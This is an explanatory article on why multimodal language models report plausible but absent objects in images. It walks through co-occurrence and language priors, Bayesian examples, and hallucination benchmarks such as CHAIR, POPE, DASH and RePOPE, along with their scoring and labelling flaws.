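# Why multimodal models report plausible objects that are not there

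## What object hallucination is and how expectation can cause it

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video as input as well as text. These models sometimes report objects that are not in a picture when they describe it or answer questions about it. Researchers call this error object hallucination. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define it as output that is inconsistent with the objects in the image. They count only whole objects, not errors in colour, number or position.

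Models often invent objects that would make sense in the scene. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) edited a photograph so that a boy's open baseball glove was empty, then asked a multimodal model what was inside it. The model answered that the boy was playing baseball and that the glove held a ball with red stitching, which looked slightly compressed from the impact of a bat. Gloves at ball games often do hold balls, so the ball is a plausible absent object, meaning one that fits the scene or activity but is not there. Someone who relies on the description because they cannot see the picture has little reason to doubt it.

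### From picture to answer

Most multimodal models have three parts. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a typical arrangement. A vision encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers. A connecting network, the merger, then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one "visual token", a list of the same length as those the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question together. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patches in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL sit in the language model's context like any other token. Some newer designs drop the encoder and feed in almost raw patches, though Chen, Ni and colleagues still treat these as the exception in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026).

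The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given everything in its context, picks one, and adds it to the context. If the question is "Is there a ball in the image?", the answer depends on whether "Yes" or "No" gets a higher probability. The model does not use a list of detected objects to compute these probabilities, which depend on both the image and the patterns learned in training. In a longer description, they also depend on the model's own earlier words, so writing "playing baseball" makes "ball" more likely a few words later.

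Those habits come from both text alone and images paired with text. The language model is first trained on text alone. The Qwen Team then trained only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data, and afterwards trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of mixed images and text. Bats and balls often appear together in both kinds of data.

### Co-occurrence and two kinds of prior

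Co-occurrence is how often two things appear together in a set of images or texts. The usual way to express it is a conditional probability, the share of images with A that also contain B:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{\text{number of images with both A and B}}{\text{number of images with A}}$$

Suppose 1,000 photographs in a collection show a bat and 600 of those also show a ball. Then P(ball | bat) is 0.6. If 800 photographs in the collection show a ball, P(bat | ball) is 600/800, or 0.75, so the direction matters. P(B | A) also depends on how common B is in general. People appear in so many photographs that P(person | A) is high for almost any A. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) correct for this with pointwise mutual information, log[P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))], which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would by chance. Their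 ranking for a baseball scene included a power outlet as well as a cap, a mound, a base, a ball and a glove.

A co-occurrence prior is a model's learned tendency to expect an object because the objects, setting or activity that usually appear with it are visible. Counting co-occurrences in the training images cannot by itself show that a model has this prior, because the model may not have learned the pattern.

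A language prior is a tendency to give the answer that the text alone makes likely, whatever the image shows. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach." In the photograph, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball, but a model may fill in "volleyball". To measure the prior, Fang and colleagues remove the image and compare the probabilities the model gives to its preferred word and to the correct word. The score is the preferred word's probability divided by the sum of the two. A score near 1 means that the sentence alone makes the preferred word much more likely than the correct one.

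Removing the image also separates the two priors in principle. The pull toward "volleyball" remains because it comes from the words. Any expectation that came from seeing a bat disappears, provided the question doesn't mention the bat, as in "Is there a ball in the image?"

Actual experiments rarely separate the two priors this cleanly, mostly because their questions mention the companion objects. Zhou and colleagues test co-occurrence by erasing objects, and language priors by altering attributes, such as giving a squirrel spiky quills. But one of their erasure questions is whether there are four wheels beneath the blue skateboard, and a model could guess "yes" from the word "skateboard" without the photograph. Researchers also use the terms differently. Khayatan and colleagues discuss learned co-occurrence as part of the dominance of language priors, while Zhou and colleagues list the two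 as separate causes. In *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) estimate a model's prior from its answer without the image, which they acknowledge is only a proxy. It is a poor proxy for a co-occurrence prior, because removing the image also removes the companion objects that trigger the expectation.

The wording of a question can add a push of its own. Khayatan and colleagues asked about a present object, an unrelated absent object and a plausible absent object in each image, and then put a question that took the plausible object for granted, such as asking which logo appears on a cap that is not there. On the half of their test built from human-labelled objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 94.0% of the present objects, 97.2% of the unrelated ones and 81.5% of the plausible ones. It rejected the false assumption in only 64.8% of cases. The fall from 97.2%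 to 81.5% is what one would expect from a co-occurrence prior, and Khayatan and colleagues read it that way. It could also partly reflect eyesight. A batting helmet can pass for a cap, whereas little at a ball game can pass for a statue, which was the unrelated object in their baseball example. (Whether the encoder misses the absence or the language model overrules it is a further question, though *NoLan* (2026) reports that the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 could often detect what the whole model got wrong.)

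### Parts, activities and settings

Expectation can start from different things in a picture, and Zhou and colleagues distinguish three.

Seeing an object can lead a model to report a part of it that is missing. Researchers erased the handle of a wok from an image and asked a model about the handle's texture, and the model described a handle. Their rule of thumb for whether an object and its part belong in this category is whether the possessive sounds natural, as in "the wok's handle."

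A model may report a tool or other participant that an activity usually involves, even when the image doesn't show one. For example, the model that reported a ball in the boy's empty glove had first written that he was playing baseball, then added the ball that the game requires.

A setting can prompt a model to report objects usually found there. When one model was asked about a laptop that was no longer on an office desk, its answer first described an office with a telephone, a monitor, a desk and a printer, then placed the laptop among them.

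Each source accounts for a sizeable share of the errors that Zhou and colleagues classified, but the classification is uncertain. A language model assigned the labels based on the chain of thought, the reasoning that the tested models wrote out before answering, which may not reveal what produced the answer. The categories also overlap, since a glove suggests a ball even when nobody is playing. Still, they differ in how hard it is to rule out the expected object. A wok's handle has a fixed place, so checking the rim should be enough. A laptop could be anywhere in an office, even half under some papers, so ruling it out means checking the whole picture. A ball in play is small, often blurred, and could be almost anywhere on the field.

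### When expectation is reasonable

An expectation is useful when the view is poor, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how useful. The odds after looking (the posterior odds) equal the odds before looking (the prior odds) multiplied by the strength of the evidence. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) recounts that researchers who study human vision have long described seeing in this way.

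The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 90 of every 100 photographs of baseball games show a ball, so the prior odds of a ball are 9 to 1. In one blurred photograph of a game, no ball stands out. Such a view is five times as likely when there is no ball as when there is one, so the evidence favors there being no ball by 5 to 1.

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{9}{5}, \qquad \text{probability of a ball} = \frac{9}{14} \approx 64\%$$

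Cars are rare on baseball fields, so the prior odds of a car in the same photograph might be 1 to 99. If the evidence again counts 5 to 1 against, the posterior odds are 1 to 495, a probability of about 0.2%. The same weak evidence leaves a ball more likely than not and a car very unlikely. "Yes" is the better answer about the ball, even though it will be wrong for 36 of every 100 such photographs. Those 36 answers are object hallucinations, and a perfect reasoner with the same blurred view would give them too.

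Sharpen the photograph until the evidence counts 100 to 1 against a ball. The posterior odds fall to 9 to 100, about 8%, and the right answer is now "no". A model that still answers "yes" has let its expectation outweigh clear evidence, and this is the error proper. One way to get there is to discount what the picture shows. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum, and the discount becomes a weight *w* on the evidence:

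$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log 9 - w \log 100$$

With *w* = 1, the probability of a ball is 8%. With *w* = 0.35, it is back at 64%, because the sharp photograph's evidence of 100 to 1 then counts as only about 5 to 1, no more than the blurred photograph's.

Some evidence suggests that real models combine information in roughly this form. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small open models a text passage and an image that supported different answers, then blurred the image or garbled the passage to varying degrees. Blurring the image moved answers toward the passage. A weighted sum of log-odds, fitted on inputs with at most one source degraded, explained between 69% (Gemma3-4B) and 86% (GLM-4.6V-Flash) of the variation when both were degraded. Barua and colleagues do not conclude that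 the models are rational, and the weights they fitted often differ from 1. They also tested an image against a passage and did not vary the prior independently, so their experiment supports the additive form of the example much more than it supports any claim about learned expectations of balls.

The prior odds in the example hold for ordinary photographs. If a researcher selects only ball games without a ball, the odds change, and a model that still uses 9 to 1 will do badly on that test while doing well elsewhere. Chen, Hu and Luo asked models the same question about matched pairs of images, such as an ordinary dog and a two-headed one. Expecting one head helps with the first picture and hurts with the second. When Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B got an atypical picture wrong, they tended to choose the answer they already preferred without any picture. A high error rate on plausible but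 absent objects is therefore good evidence that expectation influences answers, but whether it influences them too much depends on how clearly the pictures show that the object is absent.

### How tests score the answers

Many of the experiments use probes, which are yes-or-no questions, each about one object in one image or video. Five measures summarise the results. The last column of the table gives the scores of a model that always answers "yes" on a balanced test, with 50 present and 50 absent objects.

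| Measure | Calculation | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all answers | 50% |
| Precision | correct "yes" answers ÷ all "yes" answers | 50% |
| Recall | correct "yes" answers ÷ all probes about present objects | 100% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 67% |
| Yes rate | "yes" answers ÷ all answers | 100% |

A model that says "yes" to every question on a balanced test, where half the objects are present, has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 67%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023, had exactly these scores on two of their three sets of probes. An F1 of 67% can therefore come from a model that has not distinguished present objects from absent ones. A model that always says "no" also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is zero because its recall is zero. The most direct measure of object hallucination is the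 share of absent objects that the model says are present. Papers often omit this figure, but on a balanced test it equals twice the yes rate minus the recall.

The yes rate can also be misleading, because a model can say "yes" about as often as it should and still answer most questions wrongly. In *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six of every ten probes concern a present object, so always saying "yes" would earn 60% accuracy and an F1 of 75%. LLaVA-v1.5-13B had a yes rate of 57.7%, close to the true share, but most of its "yes" answers were wrong and its accuracy was only 33.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 44.5%, seldom invented an object but missed more than half of the probes about real ones.

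Accuracy doesn't show whether a model failed to recognise an object or recognised it but followed a misleading prompt, so Wang and colleagues add two scores. One measures how often a model recognises a present but unusual object in a close crop. The other measures how well its answers hold up as the prompt contradicts the picture with growing certainty. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 got almost the same score for recognition, 89.1 and 88.7. For resistance to the prompt they got 8.4 and 81.5. The recognition score makes InstructBLIP look better than it is, because it uses only present objects and so rewards any model that readily says "yes". The gap in the second score is too large to explain this way, but that score mostly measures resistance to false statements in the prompt rather than to expectations created by the scene itself.

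## Whether invented objects follow the training data

If models report a ball because balls often appear with bats, the objects they invent should mostly be ones that often appear with the objects actually in the picture. Researchers check this by collecting the models' captions, picking out the invented objects and comparing them with counts from labelled photographs. The method works on any model that can write a caption, and it is older than multimodal models.

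### Scoring a caption

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure that later studies still use, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

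One system described a photograph with no bench in it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." A program matches the nouns in a caption to the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so "woman" counts as "person". One of the three objects in this caption is invented, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. Its CHAIRs is 1 because it contains at least one invented object. A second system's caption ended at the phone and scored 0 on both. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, by 0.87 to 0.54.

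An object counts as present if it appears in either COCO's labels or the captions people wrote for the image. Each source includes objects the other misses, because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave much of what they see out of a caption.

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) interprets CHAIRi as the probability that an object the model names is invented. Neither version of CHAIR penalises omissions, so a model that names few objects scores well. In *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, Datta and Sundararaman (2025) found an invented object in 4% of InstructBLIP's captions and 51% of LLaVA's, but InstructBLIP named 2.2 objects per caption and LLaVA named 5.0.

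### Misread pictures and habits of language

Rohrbach and colleagues wanted to know whether captioning systems invent objects because they misread the picture or because they follow habits of wording. For comparison, they trained a simple image model that estimated the probability of each object from the image alone, and a simple language model that ranked possible next words using only the words written so far. An invented object's "language consistency" is 1 divided by its rank in the language model's list.

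One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork in the image. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language-only model's top guesses for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", in that order, so "fork" has a language consistency of 1. The error seems to come from learned wording patterns.

The team then removed components from one captioning system, TopDown, and scored each version. CHAIRi ranged from 7.5% for the full system to 18.2% for one of the reduced versions. The more objects a version invented, the more its errors tended to resemble the language-only model's rather than the image-only model's.

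This doesn't isolate a co-occurrence prior, though. The image-only model was trained on whole photographs, so it may also have learned that tables go with plates. It could then predict a table when it sees a plate, and the error would count as visual.

A more direct test in the same paper used a division of COCO in which the object pairs in the test captions do not occur in the training captions. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for FC, a simpler system. Systems that rely on familiar pairs should do worse on this division, but the test photographs also changed, so harder pictures may explain some of the rise.

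### A score for co-occurrence

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, brought the question to multimodal models. They had MiniGPT-4 describe 5,000 COCO images and gave each description *s* a co-occurrence score:

$$\text{CoScore}_s = \sum_{i=1}^{n_h} \; \sum_{\substack{j=1 \\ o_{s,j} \neq o_{s,i}}}^{n_r+n_h} \frac{|S(o_{s,i}) \cap S(o_{s,j})|}{|S(o_{s,i})| + |S(o_{s,j})|}$$

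Here *n_h* is the number of invented objects in the description, *n_r* is the number of real ones, and S(*o*) is the set of descriptions that mention object *o*. The formula pairs each invented object with every other object in the description. For each pair, it divides the number of descriptions that mention both objects by the number that mention the first plus the number that mention the second. A pair scores 0 if the objects never appear together and 0.5 if they always do.

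Take a description that mentions a table, a plate and an invented fork, with made-up counts. Suppose 600 descriptions mention a table, 300 a plate and 200 a fork, while 160 mention both fork and table and 150 both fork and plate. The score is

$$\frac{160}{200+600} + \frac{150}{200+300} = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$$

Zhou, Cui and colleagues report that descriptions with invented objects tended to score higher than those without. The formula as printed makes this result almost inevitable, because a description with no invented objects has nothing to sum over and so scores 0, however closely its objects belong together.

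The researchers probably computed something different from what the printed formulas describe. They later reported what share of the descriptions with above-average scores contained hallucinations. If accurate descriptions all scored 0, that share would have to be 100%. The reported figure for MiniGPT-4 is 10.6%, so at least one of the two printed formulas is not the one they used. The most likely correction is to sum over all objects, real and invented, but then length alone could link high scores to hallucination, because a description with more objects has more pairs to add up and more chances to include a mistake. An average per pair would avoid this.

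The paper also has a theorem, which states that training on fewer co-occurring pairs lowers the error rate. Its proof points the other way. Let ρ be the share of training samples that contain both objects, *A* the combined strength of their visual signals and *c* the noise. The printed error rate simplifies to

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{A}{\sqrt{A + 2c/\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls as ρ rises, so by this formula more co-occurrence means fewer errors. The derivation also covers only test pictures in which both objects are present or both are absent. A ball game without a ball never comes up.

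The other two factors in the paper are uncertainty and position. An object's uncertainty score is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the word when writing it. MiniGPT-4 invented a window in one description of people around a table, having given "window" a probability of 0.15, for a score of 1.9, and "book" 0.17. Across 200 hand-checked images, most invented objects had high uncertainty scores. That looks more like choosing among several objects that would suit the room than strongly favoring one.

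Invented objects cluster near the end of descriptions, as measured by the position score, which is a word's place divided by the description's length. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Deleting the first sentence of its descriptions lowered CHAIRs from 51.0% to 49.8%, while deleting the fifth lowered it to 37.0%. Errors may build on one another as the text grows. Models may also describe the main subject first and leave small background objects, which are harder to see, until last.

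### How often chance would pick the usual companion

Datta and Sundararaman used a stricter criterion. For each invented object, they checked whether the caption had already mentioned something that appeared with that object more often than with any other in the training data. On 2,000 COCO images, this was true of 20% of the objects LLaVA invented and 16% of those mPLUG-Owl invented. Both are open models from 2023. The version of LLaVA tested uses a language model with 13 billion parameters, and mPLUG-Owl uses one with 7 billion.

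These percentages come without a chance rate, and the strength of the result depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a caption has already named three objects, each with a different top companion. If the model picked its invented object at random from the other 77 kinds, it would pick one of the three companions 3/77 of the time, or about 4%. An observed rate of 20% would be a strong effect compared with that.

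But models invent some objects much more often than others. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that the 30 most common COCO objects made up about 70% of invented objects, an average of 2.3% each. Top companions are usually common objects too, so three of them would account for about 7% of inventions even if the model ignored the picture. A few objects are far above that average. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the dining table was the most frequent invention of nearly every system they tested. If tables made up 10% of inventions and were one of the three companions, the chance rate would be about 14%, and mPLUG-Owl's 16% would be barely above it.

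A fair baseline would be easy to compute by pairing each invented object with the earlier words of a caption for a different photograph and counting the matches. Only matches in excess of that count would suggest that the model had responded to the particular scene.

Lu and colleagues give similar figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They report that 98% of its invented objects co-occur with objects it correctly named, 25.9% are the most frequent companion of such an object, and 67.9% are among the five most frequent. The 98% means little, because with only 80 kinds of object and hundreds of thousands of photographs, almost any two kinds will appear together in at least one photograph. The 67.9% is harder to dismiss but has the same problem, since four real objects with five companions each could cover up to 20 kinds, most of them common. For their training method, Lu and colleagues count companions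 in the model's own descriptions. If they did so here as well, the model's earlier inventions affected which objects counted as companions.

### Whether earlier words act as context

Datta and Sundararaman suggest that objects a model has already mentioned can lead it to invent others, as objects in the picture can. Their figures of 20% and 16% cannot establish this, because most objects mentioned earlier are also in the picture.

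They also measured how similar each invented object is to other objects, using lists of numbers that place words with related uses close together. LLaVA's inventions had an average similarity of 0.38 to the nearest object in the picture. Including the caption's earlier words in the comparison raised this to 0.41, but adding words can never lower the highest similarity, so the rise isn't evidence that those words had an influence. The average similarity to the nearest of COCO's three most common objects was higher still, at 0.50. This comparison is also uneven, because an invented object can be one of those common objects, which gives a similarity of 1, but can't be one of the objects in the picture.

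Rohrbach and colleagues had better evidence in 2018. They ran TopDown twice on the same picture, once freely and once with the names of absent objects blocked. The two captions matched up to the first invented object, and the words that followed it differed 47.3% of the time. In some cases one invented object led to another, as when a cat led to a chair or a dog to a frisbee. The picture was the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from the words. Not every changed word was a new error, since a different noun often needs a different continuation.

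*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorted the words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO images by how much they depended on the image. Most of the words for invented objects depended on it very little, as did most of the words for correctly named objects. This suggests that the model often names an object correctly based on the preceding text, and relying on that text can also produce the errors.

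### Rare objects fool models more easily

These caption studies give co-occurrence figures for only COCO's 80 kinds of object, nearly all of them familiar. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) covered 380 kinds, searching billions of web images for ones that would make a model answer "yes" when asked about an absent object.

For each object, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In a second version of the search, an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures and then adjusted them to minimise

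$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"}) \; - \; \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\bigr)$$

The sum is small when the multimodal model is likely to answer "yes" and a separate object detector finds no such object. The researchers retrieved the 20 real images closest to each description or generated picture. They kept an image if the detector's confidence was below 10% and the model answered "yes". They then looked up 50 neighbours of each image they kept and repeated the test, so that an isolated mistake would not count as a systematic error.

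The search found more than 950,000 images that fooled PaliGemma or one of two LLaVA-NeXT models. In a human check of the PaliGemma results from the second version, 5.2% of the images did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear. Some errors depended on wording. PaliGemma had been through training on questions like "Is there a ball in the image?", and with a similar phrasing it said "yes" to only 31% of the images that had fooled it. Other models shared many of the errors. From images that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, Augustin and colleagues built a test with 1,341 images of absent objects, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly said "yes" to 23.3% of them. (These images were chosen because they fool models, so this is no guide to everyday error rates.)

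Fooling images were easiest to find for rare objects. The researchers sorted the objects in OpenImages, another labelled collection, by frequency and compared four groups of 25 objects. For PaliGemma, the rarest group yielded an average of 506 fooling images per object, and the number fell as objects became more common. The LLaVA-NeXT models showed the same trend.

The caption studies, in which common objects dominate, don't necessarily contradict this, because they measure something different. A model writing a caption chooses which objects to name and seldom chooses a rare one, whereas in DASH the question names the object. If that object is rare, the model may have learned little about what it looks like, and may then rely mostly on the surroundings.

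The ptarmigan, a mountain bird that PaliGemma reported on bare mountainsides, shows how an object can be rare overall but strongly associated with a scene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of a million photographs has 10,000 of mountainsides and 100 of ptarmigans, and that 80 photographs show both. Then P(mountainside | ptarmigan) is 80%, but P(ptarmigan | mountainside) is only 0.8%. Asked whether an empty slope has a ptarmigan on it, a model that used the second figure as its expectation would answer "no", while one that had only learned that ptarmigan pictures look like mountains might answer "yes". The pair is strongly linked by pointwise mutual information, which corrects for how common each object is, because the two appear together 80 times as often as chance would predict. People might have almost no such link to mountains, but they are so common in photographs that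 a model could still be more likely to invent a person than a ptarmigan in a caption.

So frequency seems to predict which objects a model will mention unprompted, while distinctive association seems to predict which ones it will say are present when asked. This would reconcile the findings, though none of these studies tested it directly. Web captions may also explain the ptarmigan, because several American peaks and ridges are called "Ptarmigan" and the model may have learned to connect the word with mountains that have no bird on them.

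### What else could produce the pattern

Many of the DASH errors have little to do with which objects usually appear together. Models mistook stacked oranges for a puck, baobab trees for a sausage and water bottles for a horizontal bar, presumably because of their shape. They also reported a beehive in portraits of women, and "beehive" is also the name of a hairstyle. In ordinary photographs, such causes are harder to distinguish from co-occurrence, because objects that look alike are often found in the same places. If a model reports a fork when the photograph shows a spoon beside a plate, it may have inferred the fork from the plate or simply misread the spoon.

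Some objects counted as invented are actually in the image. Augustin and colleagues rechecked 137 images from POPE, a yes-or-no test for which Li and colleagues chose absent objects partly by how often they appear in the dataset, alone or with other objects. In all 137 cases, PaliGemma had answered "yes" about an object that was absent according to the COCO labels. The object was present in 35 of the images and another 31 were unclear, so nearly half the supposed errors were doubtful. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the test's images and found that label errors were unevenly spread across its parts. Correcting them changed the ranking of models.

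Missing labels can make a model seem to rely on a co-occurrence prior. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most label errors in the older Pascal VOC dataset are unlabeled objects, especially small ones. In a dining room, an unlabeled object is likely to be a fork or a cup. If a model correctly reports the fork, the fork counts as invented, and forks often appear with plates. A model that recognized every object and had no co-occurrence prior would therefore produce the same correlation between supposedly invented objects and their usual surroundings.

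A convincing correlation would therefore need checked labels, a baseline for how often the model invents each object regardless of the scene, and a control for visual similarity. None of the co-occurrence figures from the caption studies has all three. The figures are consistent with a co-occurrence prior, and the rise in errors on unfamiliar pairs makes one more likely, but they don't show how strong it is. Researchers have to edit the bat out of the photograph to learn whether the model would still report the ball, because even perfect counts couldn't show that.

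## How POPE asks about objects that are not there

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues built in 2023, has become a standard test of object hallucination. Its yes-or-no questions let researchers compare a model's answers about absent objects that suit the scene with its answers about absent objects that don't, without editing the photographs.

### From labelled photographs to questions

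Scores based on captions were unstable because they varied with the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a "short caption", 10.5% of the objects it named were not in the image, compared with 18.8% when they asked for a "brief description". POPE instead uses questions about one object at a time, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and checks whether the model answers yes or no.

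Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 COCO photographs that each had more than three labelled objects. COCO's annotators looked for all 80 kinds of object in every photograph, so POPE treats any kind without a label as absent. Each photograph gets three questions about labelled kinds, where the right answer is "yes", and three about unlabelled kinds, where it is "no", for a total of 3,000 questions.

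The test has three versions. They share the photographs and the questions about present objects, and differ only in how they choose the absent ones:

- The random version draws three absent objects by chance.
- The popular version takes the three absent objects that appear in the most photographs across the whole dataset.
- The adversarial version ranks objects by how often they appear together with the objects in this photograph, and takes the top three that are absent.

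The answers agree well with what models write unprompted. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only 5 of them appeared in its captions. Li and colleagues also report that rewording the question hardly changes the score, but they tested this on LLaVA, which answered "yes" to almost everything. Answering this way is enough to keep F1 near 67%, however the question is worded.

### Three choices for one photograph

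Suppose a photograph shows a person, a baseball bat and a baseball glove, but no ball. For each absent object, the table gives invented counts of how many photographs in a collection show it and how many show it together with the objects that are present.

| Absent object | All photographs | With a person | With a bat | With a glove | Sum of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1,300 | 800 | 40 | 35 | 875 |
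| Sports ball | 450 | 420 | 150 | 160 | 730 |
| Car | 1,200 | 600 | 30 | 25 | 655 |
| Dining table | 1,150 | 600 | 2 | 2 | 604 |
| Bench | 550 | 300 | 60 | 55 | 415 |
| Toaster | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The random version might ask about a toaster. The popular version goes by the first column of counts and asks about a chair, a car and a dining table. The adversarial version, if it goes by the sums, asks about a chair, a ball and a car. (The POPE paper doesn't specify how to combine the counts for several present objects. Taking the most frequent absent companion of each one in turn would give a chair, a ball and a bench.)

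The chair is included because people and chairs are both common, and it has little to do with baseball. In the table, a third of the photographs of balls also show a bat, compared with 3% of the photographs of chairs. Pointwise mutual information would reflect this difference, but POPE ranks objects by raw co-occurrence counts, so many of its adversarial objects may be included only because they are common.

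Mohammad and Younis (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*. For each object, they found the five others most strongly associated with it by pointwise mutual information. They called a question misleading if the object was absent but at least two of those five were in the picture. Only 1% to 9% of POPE's questions qualified, depending on the version, out of a possible 50%. A later test, ORIC, chooses absent objects by how well they fit the particular picture.

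### The results in 2023

Li and colleagues tested five open models. Each cell gives accuracy, F1 and yes rate, in percent.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 / 89.3 / 55.2 | 81.4 / 83.5 / 62.6 | 74.4 / 78.5 / 69.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 / 78.9 / 54.8 | 68.3 / 72.2 / 64.1 | 66.6 / 71.4 / 66.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 / 68.7 / 95.4 | 52.4 / 67.7 / 97.4 | 50.8 / 67.0 / 99.1 |
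| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 / 68.1 / 96.2 | 50.6 / 66.8 / 98.6 | 50.7 / 66.8 / 98.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 / 66.7 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 66.7 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 66.7 / 100.0 |

These yes rates and the models' recall imply that InstructBLIP reported 16% of the random absent objects, 31% of the popular ones and 45% of the adversarial ones. For MiniGPT-4, the shares are 27%, 46% and 50%.

The pattern also appeared in two other image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, where a segmentation program supplied the labels. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 85.8% on random objects to 65.5% on adversarial ones in A-OKVQA, and from 83.9% to 64.3% in GQA.

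### Why the fall counts for more than the yes rate

All three versions use the same photographs and the same questions about present objects, so the fall in accuracy must come from the choice of absent objects. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain the fall, because it would cause errors on toasters as often as on balls. MultiModal-GPT had the highest yes rate of the five models, answering "yes" to every question, and its accuracy did not fall at all. Its yes rate can't show any effect of co-occurrence, because a model that already answers "yes" for every random object cannot do so more often for plausible ones.

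A high yes rate can also come from the scoring code. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B has several vocabulary entries for "yes" and for "no", with and without a capital letter or a leading space. Some code compares the probabilities of two lower-case entries that the model never produced in 9,000 answers. On the adversarial version, that code counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". The model's answers were the same, but the yes rate rose from 45% to 76% and F1 fell from 82.2% to 76.1%. The drop in F1 between the random and adversarial versions also grew, from 4.9 points to 7.9. Jayakumar and Thilak could not tell whether any published score came from such code.

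Only part of the fall suggests an effect of co-occurrence. The step from random to popular could reflect a habit of reporting common objects in any scene, so the step from popular to adversarial is better evidence. The share of absent objects that InstructBLIP reported rose by 15 points in the first step and 13 in the second. For MiniGPT-4, it rose by 19 and then 4, so most of that model's fall could come from object frequency alone. This split is rough because some objects, such as chairs, are both common and plausible in many rooms, so the popular version also tests some expectations about the scene.

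Confusion between objects that look alike may also contribute, and it is a problem in the caption studies too. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the adversarial choice with a question about a snowboard in a picture of a skier, and skis can look like a snowboard.

### Wrong labels

For *RePOPE*, two people re-examined all 500 photographs and agreed on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous.

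| POPE's label | Actually present | Actually absent | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent, random | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Absent, popular | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| Absent, adversarial | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |

In the adversarial version, about 33 of the 1,500 objects labeled absent were in the images, and about 110 more were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a thin stripe of carrot in some coleslaw. The ambiguous cases include a teddy bear, which could be counted as a bear.

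Plausible objects attract these errors because annotators can only overlook an object that is there. Let *p* be the share of similar scenes that contain the object, and *m* the share of present objects that annotators miss. Then

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

Suppose annotators miss 5% of objects. If an object appears in 60% of scenes of a given type, the chance that it is present when it has no label is 0.03/0.43, or 7%. If it appears in 1% of them, the chance is 0.05%. The adversarial rule selects for the more common kind of object. A correct "yes" about an object that is present but unlabeled counts as a hallucination, as in the caption studies, and this enlarges the drop in scores from random to adversarial questions.

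The counts in *RePOPE* can be used to estimate how much of the fall this explains. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B reported 4% of the random absent objects and 24% of the adversarial ones, a gap of 20 points. Among objects that the relabelling confirmed were absent, the gap is about 15 points. For InternVL2.5-78B, it shrinks from 6.7 points to about 4. Bad labels therefore produced roughly a quarter of the gap for the 26B model and two-fifths for the 78B model.

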